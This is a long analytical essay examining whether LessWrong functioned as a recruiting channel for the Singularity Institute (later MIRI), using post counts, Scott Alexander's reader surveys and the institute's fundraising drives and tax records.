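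Vassar's admission is the best evidence that some of this was deliberate, though the word "hide" may be the reporter's, since she was summarising what he said. Leaving a strange idea until later is also different from denying it. In the same passage, Yudkowsky says that plenty of people would be interested in thinking skills without wanting to join an effort to save humanity. He could be explaining how rationality was used to attract recruits, but he could equally be giving a reason to offer such people a course that leaves AI out, and the institute was setting up CFAR in the summer of 2012.

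Some LessWrong users wanted the community to conceal more. The Observer had written about the group's unconventional love lives, and Yudkowsky had mentioned his own in the author's notes to his Harry Potter story. One commenter called the story one of the site's "largest recruiting tools" and thought Yudkowsky was wasting the goodwill it had earned. The commenter wanted as few things as possible to put people off LessWrong or donating. Another advised keeping alienating ideas private so that more important ones could spread, which is close to what critics accused the institute of doing.

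Others liked his openness. One said that the leader of an evil "phyg" would choose secrecy. The word is "cult" in a simple cipher, and RationalWiki's contributors say that LessWrong's users adopted this disguise after some search engines began suggesting "cult" as a term related to the site. But LessWrong's founder, the institute's best-known employee, told his Harry Potter readers about his girlfriends. If the institute had a policy of hiding whatever might deter recruits, he was not following it.

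Nobody could donate to the institute without finding out that it worked on AI. The less tangible risk was that readers who didn't know about the recruiting might trust the site's selection of topics more than if they had known who was choosing them and why.

### Argument or loyalty

Some people became fond of Yudkowsky's writing before they took up the AI cause. *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, published in Bloomberg Businessweek, describes how Sonia Joseph discovered his Harry Potter story at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She felt out of place at her suburban high school, and the story appealed to "smart outsiders". She searched for his other work and found his warnings about AI.

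Her path fits the gateway charge very well, but it doesn't show what would have convinced her. Someone can find an argument through a novel they love and then judge it on its merits, and most people need some reason to start reading about an unfamiliar subject.

RationalWiki's contributors suggest two reasons readers might believe more than the arguments justify. The first is that the Sequences are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*, and a person who has finished them may feel that anything so hard to get through must have been worth it. The second is that Yudkowsky mixed standard science with his own fringe views, so an uncritical reader may accept both. Trusting a writer who has been right before is sensible up to a point, but if the essays on bias are accurate because Kahneman's research was accurate, they show that Yudkowsky was good at explaining psychology and are weaker evidence that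 he could predict what machines would do.

There may have been social pressure too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon, and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation in the AI safety community, with a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. LessWrong had its own jargon, and its voting system rewarded comments that other members liked. But most of its readers never went to a meetup, and RationalWiki's contributors, who usually criticise the site, say that LessWrong's members changed their minds in response to good arguments more often than one might expect.

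Yudkowsky knew that loyalty could take the place of argument. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* he described affective death spirals and similar "Dark Side" forces that hold groups together. He assumed that rationalists would not want to use them, but he did not accept that rationalists must therefore always be divided and weak. He wanted them to act together and praise one another's efforts in public. A community that does this gets more done, but its members also find it harder to tell whether they agree with an argument or with their friends.

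Nobody seems to have systematically collected the evidence needed to distinguish persuasion from social pressure. A researcher could ask believers to explain the case for AI risk, name its weakest step, and say what would change their minds. People who had worked through the argument should be able to answer, while those who had absorbed the conclusion from their friends would tend to know little about the reasoning behind it.

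Surveying the same readers before and after they joined a local group would also help. If their fear of AI rose sharply after a few months of dinners with the group, though they had read nothing new, the other members probably caused the change. Simply comparing readers who attend meetups with readers who don't would be misleading, because people who already care about AI are more likely to attend.

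It would also help to know whether newcomers picked up habits that nobody had argued for very hard. If they copied the group's relationships and diets as readily as its views on AI, imitation would be the better explanation for all of them. In the Observer discussion, one donor complained about several members' "evangelical polyamory", but another reader, who was not polyamorous, had never felt that anyone there was pushing it.

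### What a recruiter's motive tells a reader

Even if all four claims were true, the institute might still be right about AI. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, which Yudkowsky explained in one of the essays that RationalWiki's contributors admire. They apply the same reasoning to him, saying that the peculiar interests of LessWrong's leading members do not affect the usefulness of its best material. Readers can verify Bayes's theorem, for example, whatever the teacher's motives.

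A teacher's motive matters more for the things a reader can't check, especially what the teacher left out. Yudkowsky also wrote about this in "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?" (2007). He imagined a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond, who mentions only the signs that it does. Each sign is real, but the buyer also has to allow for how the salesman chose them.

Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether AI is dangerous. Six each double the odds that it is, and four each halve them. A student who starts at even odds and hears all ten should finish at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If a teacher presents only the six, the student will finish at 64 to 1, or over 98 per cent, although the teacher has said nothing false. A student who knows that the teacher is recruiting can look for the other four.

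This is why disclosure matters so much when an organisation with a cause runs a school. Parents who choose a church school know who runs it, so they may be happy with the mathematics but ask more questions about how it teaches the Reformation. A reading group that a political party runs under a neutral name is more troubling, even if every book on the list is good, because the members don't know which books to be suspicious of. In 2009 LessWrong was somewhere between the two. Its founder had published his intentions, but a newcomer who read only the About page would have taken it for an Oxford project.

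Anyone who registered on LessWrong could post an objection directly under a lesson, a protection for readers that schools and reading lists don't usually provide. RationalWiki advises readers of the Sequences to look at the comments, which frequently contain detailed refutations. It adds that other users had often voted these refutations down, and enough downvotes hid a comment from view.

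## How much of the site was about AI, and how many readers agreed

If rationality was only a way into the AI mission, AI should have come up often in members' posts, or at least in their beliefs after a few years on the site. LessWrong's old lists of posts and Scott Alexander's reader surveys allow a rough check of both.

### Posts about AI

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI posts for 2009 to 2013. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) uses 28,259 LessWrong posts, but only as a baseline to compare with research on AI alignment, a later name for the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) counts posts by subject, but for a later period. No core topic made up more than 30 per cent of posts in 2021, the year before AI began to dominate the site.

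The LessWrong Wiki's list of post titles allows a rough count for the earlier years. The table below covers June and November of each year from 2009 to 2012, all after the moratorium. A post counts as being about AI if its title mentions AI, a particular AI program, the Singularity, the institute, or an idea from the institute's case, such as an intelligence explosion. The wiki gives no dates, so each month is counted from its first regular thread for open discussion or quotations to the first such thread of the next month.

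| Year | Posts in June and November | AI posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| 2010 | 61 | 6 | 10% |
| 2011 | 42 | 1 | 2% |
| 2012 | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Total | 228 | 15 | 7% |

About one post in fifteen in the sample was about AI. In November 2011, four posts were about learning to draw and one was about AI. The differences between years mean little, since one more AI post in 2011 would have doubled that year's share.

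Four of the fifteen were notices, one inviting people to become visiting fellows at the institute and three about conferences. At least two questioned parts of the institute's case: "What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?" ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion) and Alexander Kruel's "Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition", about Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky wrote only one of the fifteen, a reply to Holden Karnofsky, and Anna Salamon, Michael Vassar and Luke Muehlhauser wrote one each.

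The institute was interested in every kind of existential risk and regarded decision theory as part of its research. A looser rule therefore also counts titles about existential risk, a decision theory that LessWrong's users had developed, and puzzles involving copied minds or people unsure which observer they are. This brings the total to 24, or about one in ten.

The choice of months also lowers the count a little. The institute ran its fundraising drives at other times of year, and the wiki lists six posts about them between December 2009 and December 2012. Kruel's list of what he wanted the institute to publish came just before the first regular thread of November 2010, so it falls outside the sample. A notice about an Oxford discussion group on rationality and AI risk also falls outside it. Including both the list and the notice would add less than one percentage point.

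More seriously, the wiki's list leaves out the Discussion section, which opened in September 2010 and soon had far more posts than the main blog. The archive of LessWrong (2011) includes both sections. Its lists for 6 to 13 October, 18 to 25 October and 26 October to 1 November 2011 have 50 posts each. By the same rule, nine of the 150 posts (6 per cent) were about AI. Two of these were about an introductory AI course, and two shared videos of the Singularity Summit. Eighteen of the 150 announced meetups.

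The AI posts didn't get much attention either. Together, the nine have 101 points in the archive, two fewer than PhilGoetz's post "Things you are supposed to like" from the same month. This is partly because notices and links rarely earn many votes. Only one led to a long discussion on LessWrong, a 114-comment argument about whose wishes an AI should follow.

Judging posts by their titles can miss many that relate to AI, however. When Yudkowsky apologised for having written so much about AI before LessWrong opened, he partly meant his debate with Hanson in late 2008. But the LessWrong Wiki also lists 38 posts from the start of 2009 up to the first of his two essays about his cause, and none has AI or the Singularity in its title. Eighteen of them belonged to a series about what a future worth living in would contain, and he hoped AI would bring about that future.

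The October 2011 lists have a similar problem. They include 21 reruns of Yudkowsky's old essays, which a volunteer was reposting one a day for discussion. One of them was "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism", whose bearing on AI isn't clear from its title. The count also excludes comments, and members could bring up AI under a post on almost any topic.

So the true share was higher than 7 per cent, but AI would have been the site's main subject only if these gaps were very large. Most new posts in 2010 and 2011 were about psychology, philosophy, probability, self-improvement and meetups. If LessWrong led many readers to the AI mission, the new posts probably contributed less than the older essays, the comments and the meetups.

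The institute advertised on the site even during the moratorium. In late April 2009, Salamon posted a "SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns". The rules may have allowed this, since a notice about volunteering is not a discussion of the Singularity, but no other cause advertised for interns on LessWrong that month.

In 2012, Alexander invited people to describe LessWrong in a sentence. One wrote of people interested in social skills, philosophy and AI theory all using the same site and "not noticing each other". Another described it as a place to learn how to think correctly, and a third wrote "EY cult", using Yudkowsky's initials.

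### What readers believed in 2009

Alexander ran the first survey in April and May 2009, as the moratorium was ending, and published the answers of 166 people in *Survey Results*. He asked whether they agreed with Yudkowsky or Hanson about the Singularity. Hanson doubted that one small project could outpace the rest of the world. Of the 114 people with an opinion, 85 sided with Yudkowsky and 29 with Hanson.

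That is a majority of three to one, but LessWrong can't have had much to do with it, because the site had been open to the public for only about two months. The average respondent had spent more than a year in the community, including time on Overcoming Bias, and had read about half of that blog's posts, with slightly more of Yudkowsky's than Hanson's. Many respondents had the chance to follow the debate between the two men a few months earlier. They may have found Yudkowsky more convincing, or they may have read him because they already agreed with him.

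Another 52 respondents gave no usable opinion, so those who chose Yudkowsky's version were about half of the whole sample. The result also doesn't measure how many people supported the institute, since someone could expect an AI to improve itself very quickly without thinking that it would turn out badly or that a small charity could do anything about it.

### The question about disasters

By late 2011 the survey was much larger, and Alexander had added a question asking which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". The survey received 1,090 responses that year, as reported in *2011 Survey Results*, and 1,195 the next.

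| Disaster judged most likely | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% |

(Alexander's post gives 12.3 per cent for environmental collapse in 2011, but 145 of 1,090 people is 13.3 per cent.)

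About one respondent in six named unfriendly AI in 2011, and fewer than one in seven did in 2012. Random choice among the eight disasters would have given each 12.5 per cent. This was a poor result for an organisation that was supposedly converting its readers, though still a lot of support for a danger that most of the public had never heard of. One reader pointed out at the time that 38.5 per cent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, and wondered whether the issue was too hard for most people or whether the institute had explained it badly. Another replied that if 83.5 per cent had named unfriendly AI, everybody would have taken it as evidence of groupthink.

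Both read too much into the answers. In his write-up, Alexander called the engineered pandemic the "most feared" risk, but he had asked which disaster was most likely, and people can have good reasons to worry more about a less likely one. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would leave hundreds of millions alive to rebuild, whereas the institute expected a hostile AI to kill everyone. Someone might also think governments already spend plenty on preventing pandemics and almost nothing on AI risk, so a donation would achieve more if it went to AI risk.

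The typical respondent put the chance of such a catastrophe, from any cause, at 20 per cent. Suppose one respondent divides this into 6 per cent for an engineered pandemic, 4 per cent for unfriendly AI and 10 per cent for everything else. This person chooses the pandemic and is counted in Alexander's table among the readers who did not choose AI, but still believes there is a 4 per cent chance that AI will kill nearly everybody by the end of the century. Anyone who had learned to "shut up and multiply" would consider that an excellent reason to support the institute.

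The question's cutoff of 2100 also matters. In 2011, the median guess for the year of the Singularity was 2080, thirteen years later than in 2009. A quarter of those who guessed said 2150 or later. They could hardly name AI as the most likely disaster before 2100, even if they expected it to cause the worst disaster in history later.

Choosing "unfriendly AI" also didn't necessarily mean agreeing with the institute. Someone who thought humanity was very safe, and gave AI a 1 per cent chance and every other disaster less, would count among the 16.5 per cent. The share of readers who agreed with the institute could therefore have been a good deal higher or somewhat lower than the figures. But the figures do rule out the possibility that nearly everyone in the community thought AI was the most likely way for civilisation to end this century.

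### Who answered

About 1% of LessWrong's monthly visitors took the 2011 survey, and they were unusually keen readers. The median respondent who reported their reading time spent 15 minutes a day on the site. Casual visitors probably cared less about AI, so the survey probably overstates how common the institute's views were among all LessWrong readers.

Yet many survey respondents had never written anything on LessWrong. In 2011, 165 people said they had no karma and another 406 skipped the question, so Alexander could be sure only that the other 519 of the 1,090 had posted or commented. When he asked directly in 2012, about 46 per cent were lurkers, who read the site without writing on it, and fewer than 9 per cent had published on the main blog. The site's writers could therefore have held quite different views from the survey's respondents.

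Alexander also knew people who had built their lives around the community but never took the survey. One friend mostly used LessWrong's chat channel and had not seen the survey, and another mostly went to meetups. At least 1,390 accounts had written ten or more comments by 2012, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. Some of the other accounts belonged to people who had left.

The respondents also hadn't come mainly from places where people discussed AI. In 2011, 27.7 per cent had been reading since the days of Overcoming Bias, 23.8 per cent had come through links on other blogs, 18 per cent through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, 11.1 per cent through friends and 8.8 per cent through search engines. The most common referring blog was Common Sense Atheism, which Muehlhauser had written before he joined the institute, followed by the technology site Hacker News. In 2012, three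 respondents named the futurist blog Accelerating Future, compared with 20 each for Common Sense Atheism and Hacker News.

By 2011, most readers had arrived through atheism, technology, fiction or friends. The suspicion that LessWrong was addressing people who already accepted transhumanism fits them much less well than it fits the users of early 2009. They were the general audience Yudkowsky had wanted, but most were not the likely builders of advanced AI whom Karnofsky thought the institute should be reaching. A third of the 2011 respondents were computer scientists, but only 43 people, or 3.9 per cent, said they worked in AI.

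The audience was also changing quickly. Alexander estimated that 500 of the roughly 1,200 people who answered in 2012 had taken the survey the year before, 400 had been reading then but hadn't taken it, and 300 were new. The share who had been reading since Overcoming Bias fell to 22.4 per cent, while the share who came through the Harry Potter story rose to 22.1 per cent.

The arrival of the Harry Potter readers can explain only part of the drop in the share of respondents naming unfriendly AI, from 16.5 per cent in 2011 to 13.5 per cent in 2012. Suppose that in 2011 veterans of Overcoming Bias named AI 30 per cent of the time and everybody else about 11 per cent, which would be a very large difference. With fewer veterans in 2012, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 15.5 per cent. Chance is a reasonable candidate for the rest, because a difference of three points between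 samples of this size is only just large enough to be worth explaining.

### Readers with stronger ties to the site

A commenter under *2011 Survey Results* looked for differences between people who were more and less involved in LessWrong. Alexander had asked respondents about their karma, how much of the Sequences they had read and how long they had been in the community. The commenter put the three answers on a common scale and averaged them to score each person's involvement. The analysis covered 822 people who had answered at least one probability question and had written their answers as percentages rather than decimals.

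People with stronger ties more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. They also expected the Singularity sooner and thought humanity was less likely to reach 2100 without a disaster. The commenter reported a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in a hundred.

The commenter did not report how big the difference over AI was, but a simpler comparison gives an idea of the scale. If the 822 people were split into two equal groups and 16.5 per cent of them named AI overall, a gap of about seven points would just meet the same standard, for example 13 per cent in the less involved group and 20 per cent in the more involved one. Four out of five people in the more involved group would then still have named some other disaster or none.

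This is the best evidence in the surveys that LessWrong made people worry about AI, but it has at least three possible explanations. Reading the site may have persuaded people. Even if it persuaded nobody, those who found the AI material silly may have left before they had read much or earned much karma. Or the early arrivals, some of whom came from Yudkowsky's old mailing list, may have been worried from the start and had longer to read and post.

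The commenter also found that people with stronger ties to the community were more likely to be libertarians, but this depended almost entirely on how long they had been around. The commenter guessed that Overcoming Bias was a fairly libertarian blog and that its old readers had brought their politics with them. When the commenter measured ties by karma and reading alone, leaving out time in the community, the difference in politics disappeared but the difference over AI remained.

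So the worry about AI did not come just from the early members, as libertarianism apparently did. This is evidence against the third explanation but does not rule it out, because karma and the share of the Sequences a person had read still partly reflect when that person joined. Somebody who joined in 2007 had four years to finish the Sequences and collect karma. A better test would compare people who joined in the same year. If those who had read all of the Sequences were no more worried than those who had read a quarter, the reading probably made little difference.

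Even that test could not show whether readers had been persuaded or whether those who disagreed had left, since people tend to stop reading what they dislike. Turnover was high enough for this to matter. In 2012, about three quarters of those who had written for the main blog had taken the previous year's survey, compared with about a quarter of lurkers.

Comparing the same people's answers in both years would help show whether readers had changed their minds or sceptics had left. If readers who named nuclear war in 2011 switched to AI in 2012, and few switched the other way, something had changed their minds. If hardly anyone switched, but the people who left between the surveys had mostly been sceptical about AI, their departure would explain the difference. About 500 people took both surveys, which was enough to try this. But Alexander sorted the published 2011 answers by age to hide when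 each person had replied, and without names an outsider would struggle to match them with the 2012 answers.

Someone running LessWrong could have tested persuasion directly by sending half of the newcomers who registered in a given month links to Yudkowsky's essays on AI, and the other half links to his essays on bias. A survey six months later, including those who had stopped visiting, would have shown whether the essays on AI changed anyone's mind. It would also have shown whether the essays on bias could do so alone, as they had to for Yudkowsky's 2009 plan to work.

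### Whether members absorbed the founder's opinions

Other answers in the surveys suggest that committed readers adopted only some of Yudkowsky's beliefs. In both 2009 and 2011, people who had read more or been on the site longer gave a higher probability to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favored.

In 2009 the longest-standing and best-read members were also more likely to believe that cryonics would work. In *Survey Results*, Alexander suggested that newcomers who doubted many worlds or cryonics might want to go back and read the essays about them, so he evidently thought the essays were persuading people. By 2011 the pattern had reversed, and people with stronger ties to the site thought it less likely that a frozen person would ever be revived, yet they were more likely to have signed up for cryonics or to be considering it.

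This is consistent for someone who thinks a small chance of a very long life is worth paying for. The commenter who analysed the 822 responses found that committed members were less likely to give cryonics better than even odds, but no more likely to give it less than one chance in ten. They had become less optimistic without dismissing the idea. If the community had only absorbed its founder's enthusiasms, confidence should have grown with exposure. The difference had disappeared in 2012, however, so it is weak evidence.

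Yudkowsky's plan also required readers to get better at reasoning, and Alexander's surveys included a small test of this. He asked respondents a history question and how sure they were of their answer, to see whether they were well calibrated. Well-calibrated people are right about 80 per cent of the time when they are 80 per cent sure.

In 2011 Alexander asked for the date of Newton's *Principia*. Respondents who thought they were more likely right than wrong had a good idea of how often they would be right, and respondents overall did better than members of the public whom he had tested on other questions. In 2012 he asked when Thomas Bayes was born, allowing an error of 20 years, and people who were about 50 per cent sure were right only 17 per cent of the time. Alexander hoped that lurkers were to blame, but the roughly 210 respondents with at least two years in the community and at least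 100 karma did just as badly.

A single question is a weak test because it can mislead everyone in the same way, and a fair test would use dozens. Alexander suspected that people assumed Bayes lived more recently than he did, since the statistics named after him became popular much later. But he was still disappointed, and wrote that if members hadn't learned to avoid the one bias that is easiest to measure and to train away, "what are we even doing here?" The surveys show that involved members were more worried about AI, but not that they had become better at judging what to worry about.

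### Readers who joined another cause

Yudkowsky's idea that several causes could draw on the same rationalists was hard to test while only the institute recruited on LessWrong in an organised way. Effective altruism, which had become a separate movement by 2014, made a test possible. In a survey its members ran that year, 31 per cent of respondents said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong.

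The charities at the top of the list of gifts worked on global health and poverty. MIRI, as the institute was called by then, came fourth. So a site that belonged to an AI charity had introduced a large part of another movement's members to that movement, whose favourite charities did not work on AI. This is close to what Yudkowsky had predicted in his common-interest essay, and it counts against the view that LessWrong served only to recruit people for the institute.

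The survey has the same weakness as Alexander's, since it reached only people who came across it and chose to answer. If LessWrong's users were more likely to see it than other effective altruists were, the 31 per cent is too high. The figure also doesn't show that LessWrong had taught these people to reason, since some of them may have read one post about charity, followed a link and never come back.

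The two results also concern different groups. The list of charities covers gifts from all respondents, most of whom had not found effective altruism through LessWrong. Those who had may have given mostly to MIRI, while the others gave to charities fighting disease and poverty. If so, the site would look much more like a route to the AI mission, with effective altruism as an intermediate step. Sorting the gifts by how each donor first heard of the movement would show whether this was the case.

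Even without that breakdown, fourth place was a good result for MIRI, a small research charity with an unfamiliar purpose. It had very few measurable results to offer, and the donors it was competing for cared a great deal about them.

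## Donations and staff that came through the site

The institute mostly asked LessWrong's readers for money through matching challenges, in which a few large donors promise to match every dollar that other people give before a deadline, up to a set limit. The institute had used this method before the site existed. In May 2007, *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (Boing Boing, 2007) reported that Peter Thiel was backing a $400,000 online challenge.

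### Four drives on LessWrong

In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran the mobile app startup Quinly, offered to match donations to the institute until 20 January, up to a total of $125,000. MIRI's blog post of 21 December, *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), set out the terms and then asked whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the most expected benefit to humanity per dollar. LessWrong's users often discussed charity in similar terms. Kaj Sotala, a regular on the site, reposted the announcement there on 26 December.

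Donors reported their gifts in the comments under *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, and evidently earned upvotes for it. One user joked that the institute had "succeeded in monetizing Less Wrong by selling karma points". Yudkowsky had wanted donors to speak up like this since his essay on why rationalists can't cooperate, where he complained that donors kept quiet while critics posted. Another user praised someone for deliberately using the Ben Franklin effect, the tendency to like people more after doing them a favour. A reader who gave 500 Canadian dollars said the institute was still more than US$31,000 short.

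Donors to the drive gave the full $125,000, and the match brought the total to $250,000 for the institute's work in 2011, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011).

The summer 2011 challenge had the same limit and ran until 31 August. A user again copied the announcement from the institute's blog. The institute promised to spend the money on research and on that year's Singularity Summit. At least eleven backers funded the match this time, including Evans, the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek and the startup Quixey. Some were LessWrong users, such as Zvi Mowshowitz. The list also includes "Clippy", apparently the user who posted on LessWrong as a machine that cares only about paperclips.

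Muehlhauser posted the winter 2012 appeal. A group of donors put up $115,000 in matching funds, and the institute reached its target in January 2013, for a total of $230,000. He also posted the winter 2013 appeal, after the institute had become MIRI. Thiel matched ordinary gifts one for one, and matched gifts of at least $5,000 three for one if the donor had never given much before. A LessWrong reader's first gift of $5,000 could therefore bring in $20,000. By then MIRI was putting more effort into finding new large donors than into collecting small gifts from everybody.

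Readers seldom used their gifts to choose what the institute worked on. In an earlier challenge, the institute had listed projects that donors could fund, but Carl Shulman said in 2011 that donors had specifically funded only two papers. An outside writer had agreed to write another piece, on philanthropy and AI risk, but never delivered it, and the person who took over had not finished it.

### How much a match adds

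A matching challenge doubles the value of each gift only if the large donors would otherwise have kept their money. If Tallinn and Evans had already decided to give $125,000 whatever happened, a reader who gave $100 would have added only $100 to the institute's income. If they would have kept whatever other people failed to match, the same gift would have added $200, provided the drive would have fallen short without it. But this drive reached its limit, so an early gift may have used up matching money that a later donor would have claimed.

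A challenge can also affect the timing of donations without affecting their size. One reader in the winter 2010 thread was annoyed to have made an annual donation a few days too early, and promised to make the 2011 donation, of at least $1,000, before the deadline. That gift would count towards the drive, though the institute would probably have received it later in the year anyway.

During one of the $125,000 challenges, a Microsoft employee had $1,100 to spare, which the company would match. The donor planned to give the institute the full amount only if the challenge met its goal. If it reached 80 per cent, the institute would get 80 per cent, and the donor would spend the rest on a party and post "tasteful pictures". Each gift from someone else would therefore bring in a little more of the donor's money. The plan depended on people believing the threat, and the donor weakened it by calling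 the plan "totally non-binding".

Someone writing on the institute's behalf gave readers another reason to make small gifts, which was that it was running short of "public support" and small donations let it accept more from its major supporters. American tax law normally treats a charity as publicly supported if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Each private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support.

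If the institute took in $3 million over five years, each donor's cap would be $60,000. A donor who gave $1 million would count for $60,000 of public support, and the other $940,000 would make it harder for public support to reach a third of the total. A reader's $100 gift would count in full. Public support has to be at least half as large as all other support, so each extra dollar from a small donor makes room for about two more from donors over the cap. If small donors had given all of the $125,000 in the winter 2010 drive, they would have made room for $250,000 from large donors, though the matching money would have used up some of that.

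Even if LessWrong's readers contributed only a modest part of the budget, their donations helped the institute stay a public charity while it depended on a few rich people. Ordinary donors from elsewhere would have helped in the same way.

### The drives and the institute's income

The institute's yearly tax returns show how much the drives mattered. These figures are from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*:

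| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

Contributions are a better figure to compare with the drives than total revenue, which includes income other than gifts. In 2011 the institute earned $282,134 from its programmes, almost certainly from the Singularity Summit, most of which went on running the conference. In 2012 and 2013, asset sales also brought in more than $330,000 a year.

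The winter 2010 challenge ran across two tax years and raised $250,000, equal to 33 per cent of the institute's contributions in 2010 or 38 per cent of those in 2011. Half of this was matching funds. The other donors gave $125,000, or 17 per cent of contributions in 2010 and 19 per cent in 2011. In the winter 2012 drive, donors gave $115,000 before matching, or 11 per cent of contributions in 2012 and 9 per cent in 2013. The institute was raising more money overall, and a single drive of this kind supplied a smaller share of it.

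Some of these gifts were unrelated to LessWrong, since the institute also announced the drives on its own blog and had a mailing list. Some readers also gave outside the drives. Rain, the donor who covered more than 3 per cent of the annual costs, would have given over $19,000, based on the expenses in the institute's 2010 tax return.

### Donors who came by other routes

In 2011 a LessWrong reader went through the institute's tax returns to decide whether to support it, and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). Thiel and several other large donors had supplied most of the money. The reader had expected a broad base of small donations from "futurism enthusiasts and small scale rationalists", and wrote, "I must have been out to lunch when making this prediction."

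In 2007, Thiel gave the institute $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. None of them can have come through LessWrong, which opened two years later. They could have read Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, but Thiel, at least, was a donor before that blog began. Zahra and Cartmell also helped back the summer 2011 challenge, so these earlier donors paid part of the match when LessWrong's readers gave money that August.

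Thiel was still the largest donor after LessWrong had grown. Murray told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year, between 36 and 50 per cent of what Murray thought the institute had raised. The tax return suggests that Murray's total was too low, but Thiel's gift was still about a third of the 2010 contributions. It was twice what all the ordinary donors gave in the winter drive.

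It is less clear whether Tallinn came to the institute through LessWrong. According to the same interview, he spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, could not find one, and became a donor. This suggests that he was persuaded by the case for AI risk, or by the lack of a good answer to it, rather than by membership of a forum. He may well have read Yudkowsky first, but few LessWrong readers could have spent days interviewing people in California or given as much afterwards.

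The same names appear at the top of the institute's later records. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists every donor who has given at least $500,000 since 2000. Four of them are relevant to these years or soon after: the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, Evans, and Loren Merritt, a developer of video software. The page also gives a total of 4,488 donors over the institute's whole history. LessWrong had more than twenty times that many visitors in August 2011 alone.

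LessWrong may still have been much better than other ways of reaching small donors. In the comments under *SIAI*, the institute's Louie Helm asked for volunteers to help with fundraising. He mentioned that the institute's page on Causes, a charity service on Facebook, was stuck at $9,606.01, behind an arts charity for children in Haiti. The winter challenge had raised thirteen times as much in a month. But this comparison overstates LessWrong's advantage, because the challenge had matching money and a deadline. The institute's page also ranked about 350th on Causes, so small sums were normal there.

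### What the 2012 survey implies about the largest gift

In his 2012 survey, Scott Alexander asked how much people had given to the institute or CFAR in the past year. The 961 people who answered had given a mean of $309.30, or about $297,000 in all. Both the median and the upper quartile were zero, so at least three quarters of them had given nothing.

The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was $3,921. The mean and standard deviation are enough to estimate the size of the largest gift.

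The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring 3,921 and multiplying by the 961 answers therefore gives the sum of the squared distances, about 14.8 billion. No single distance can be more than the square root of this sum, about 121,600, so the largest gift was at most about $122,000.

The lower limit on the largest gift comes from the squares of the gifts, which add up to about 14.9 billion. Each gift's square is at most that gift times the largest gift, so the squares add up to at most the largest gift times the $297,000 given in total. The largest gift must therefore be at least 14.9 billion divided by 297,000, or about $50,000.

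One respondent therefore reported giving between $50,000 and $122,000, or between 17 and 41 per cent of the total. If the largest gift was close to $50,000, about six people must have given nearly that much each, and everyone else almost nothing. If it was close to $122,000, hundreds of people could have given the rest.

The survey's question about charity in general makes the largest gift look odd. The 950 answers to it had a mean of $444 and a standard deviation of $1,152. By the same method, nobody can have reported giving more than about $36,000 to charity. But someone reported giving at least $50,000 to the institute or CFAR, which are both charities. The donor may have skipped the general question or assumed that it meant other charities. Alexander may have removed an extreme answer from one question and not the other. An answer may also have been a typing mistake or a joke. Without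 the largest gift, the total is between $175,000 and $247,000.

Even the full $297,000 is only 30 per cent of what the institute received in contributions in 2012, and some of it went to CFAR. The total excludes donations from readers who skipped the survey, who may have given a lot. On these figures, a minority of LessWrong members gave something, a few of them gave large amounts, and the rest of the institute's money came from elsewhere, so the community as a whole did not fund the institute.

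A commenter who analysed the answers counted how many people had given anything, a measure that one huge gift cannot distort. Among consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, 15.1 per cent had donated to the institute or CFAR, compared with 5.6 per cent of everyone else. About 61 per cent of each group had given to charity in general. Since about 62 per cent of respondents were consequentialists, the overall share who had donated to the institute or CFAR must have been around 11 or 12 per cent, or about 110 respondents.

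Though no more generous, consequentialists were nearly three times as likely to choose the institute or CFAR. Yudkowsky would have expected this of readers who had learned to "shut up and multiply". They may have learned it on LessWrong, or they may have already been consequentialists and liked the site for that reason.

Respondents gave far less to charities working against ageing, an average of $13, although that cause also appealed to many LessWrong readers, who hoped for much longer lives. Unlike the Singularity Institute, those charities didn't run LessWrong or post fundraising drives there every few months. The difference suggests that access to the readers mattered, although AI risk may have seemed more urgent to them.

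### Raising money from people trained to object

In a 2012 comment, Muehlhauser wondered whether it was wise to explain so much to donors, and set out two models. In one, detailed explanations bring in money because they show donors what a charity can do for them. In the other, most donors give because they feel warmly towards the charity. Once they understand its mission, further explanation can't add much to that feeling, but each new statement gives them something to disagree with. He worried that the second model might be closer to the truth. He mentioned Scott Adams, creator of the comic strip Dilbert, who had found that readers who enjoyed nine of his blog posts might give up on Dilbert because of the tenth.

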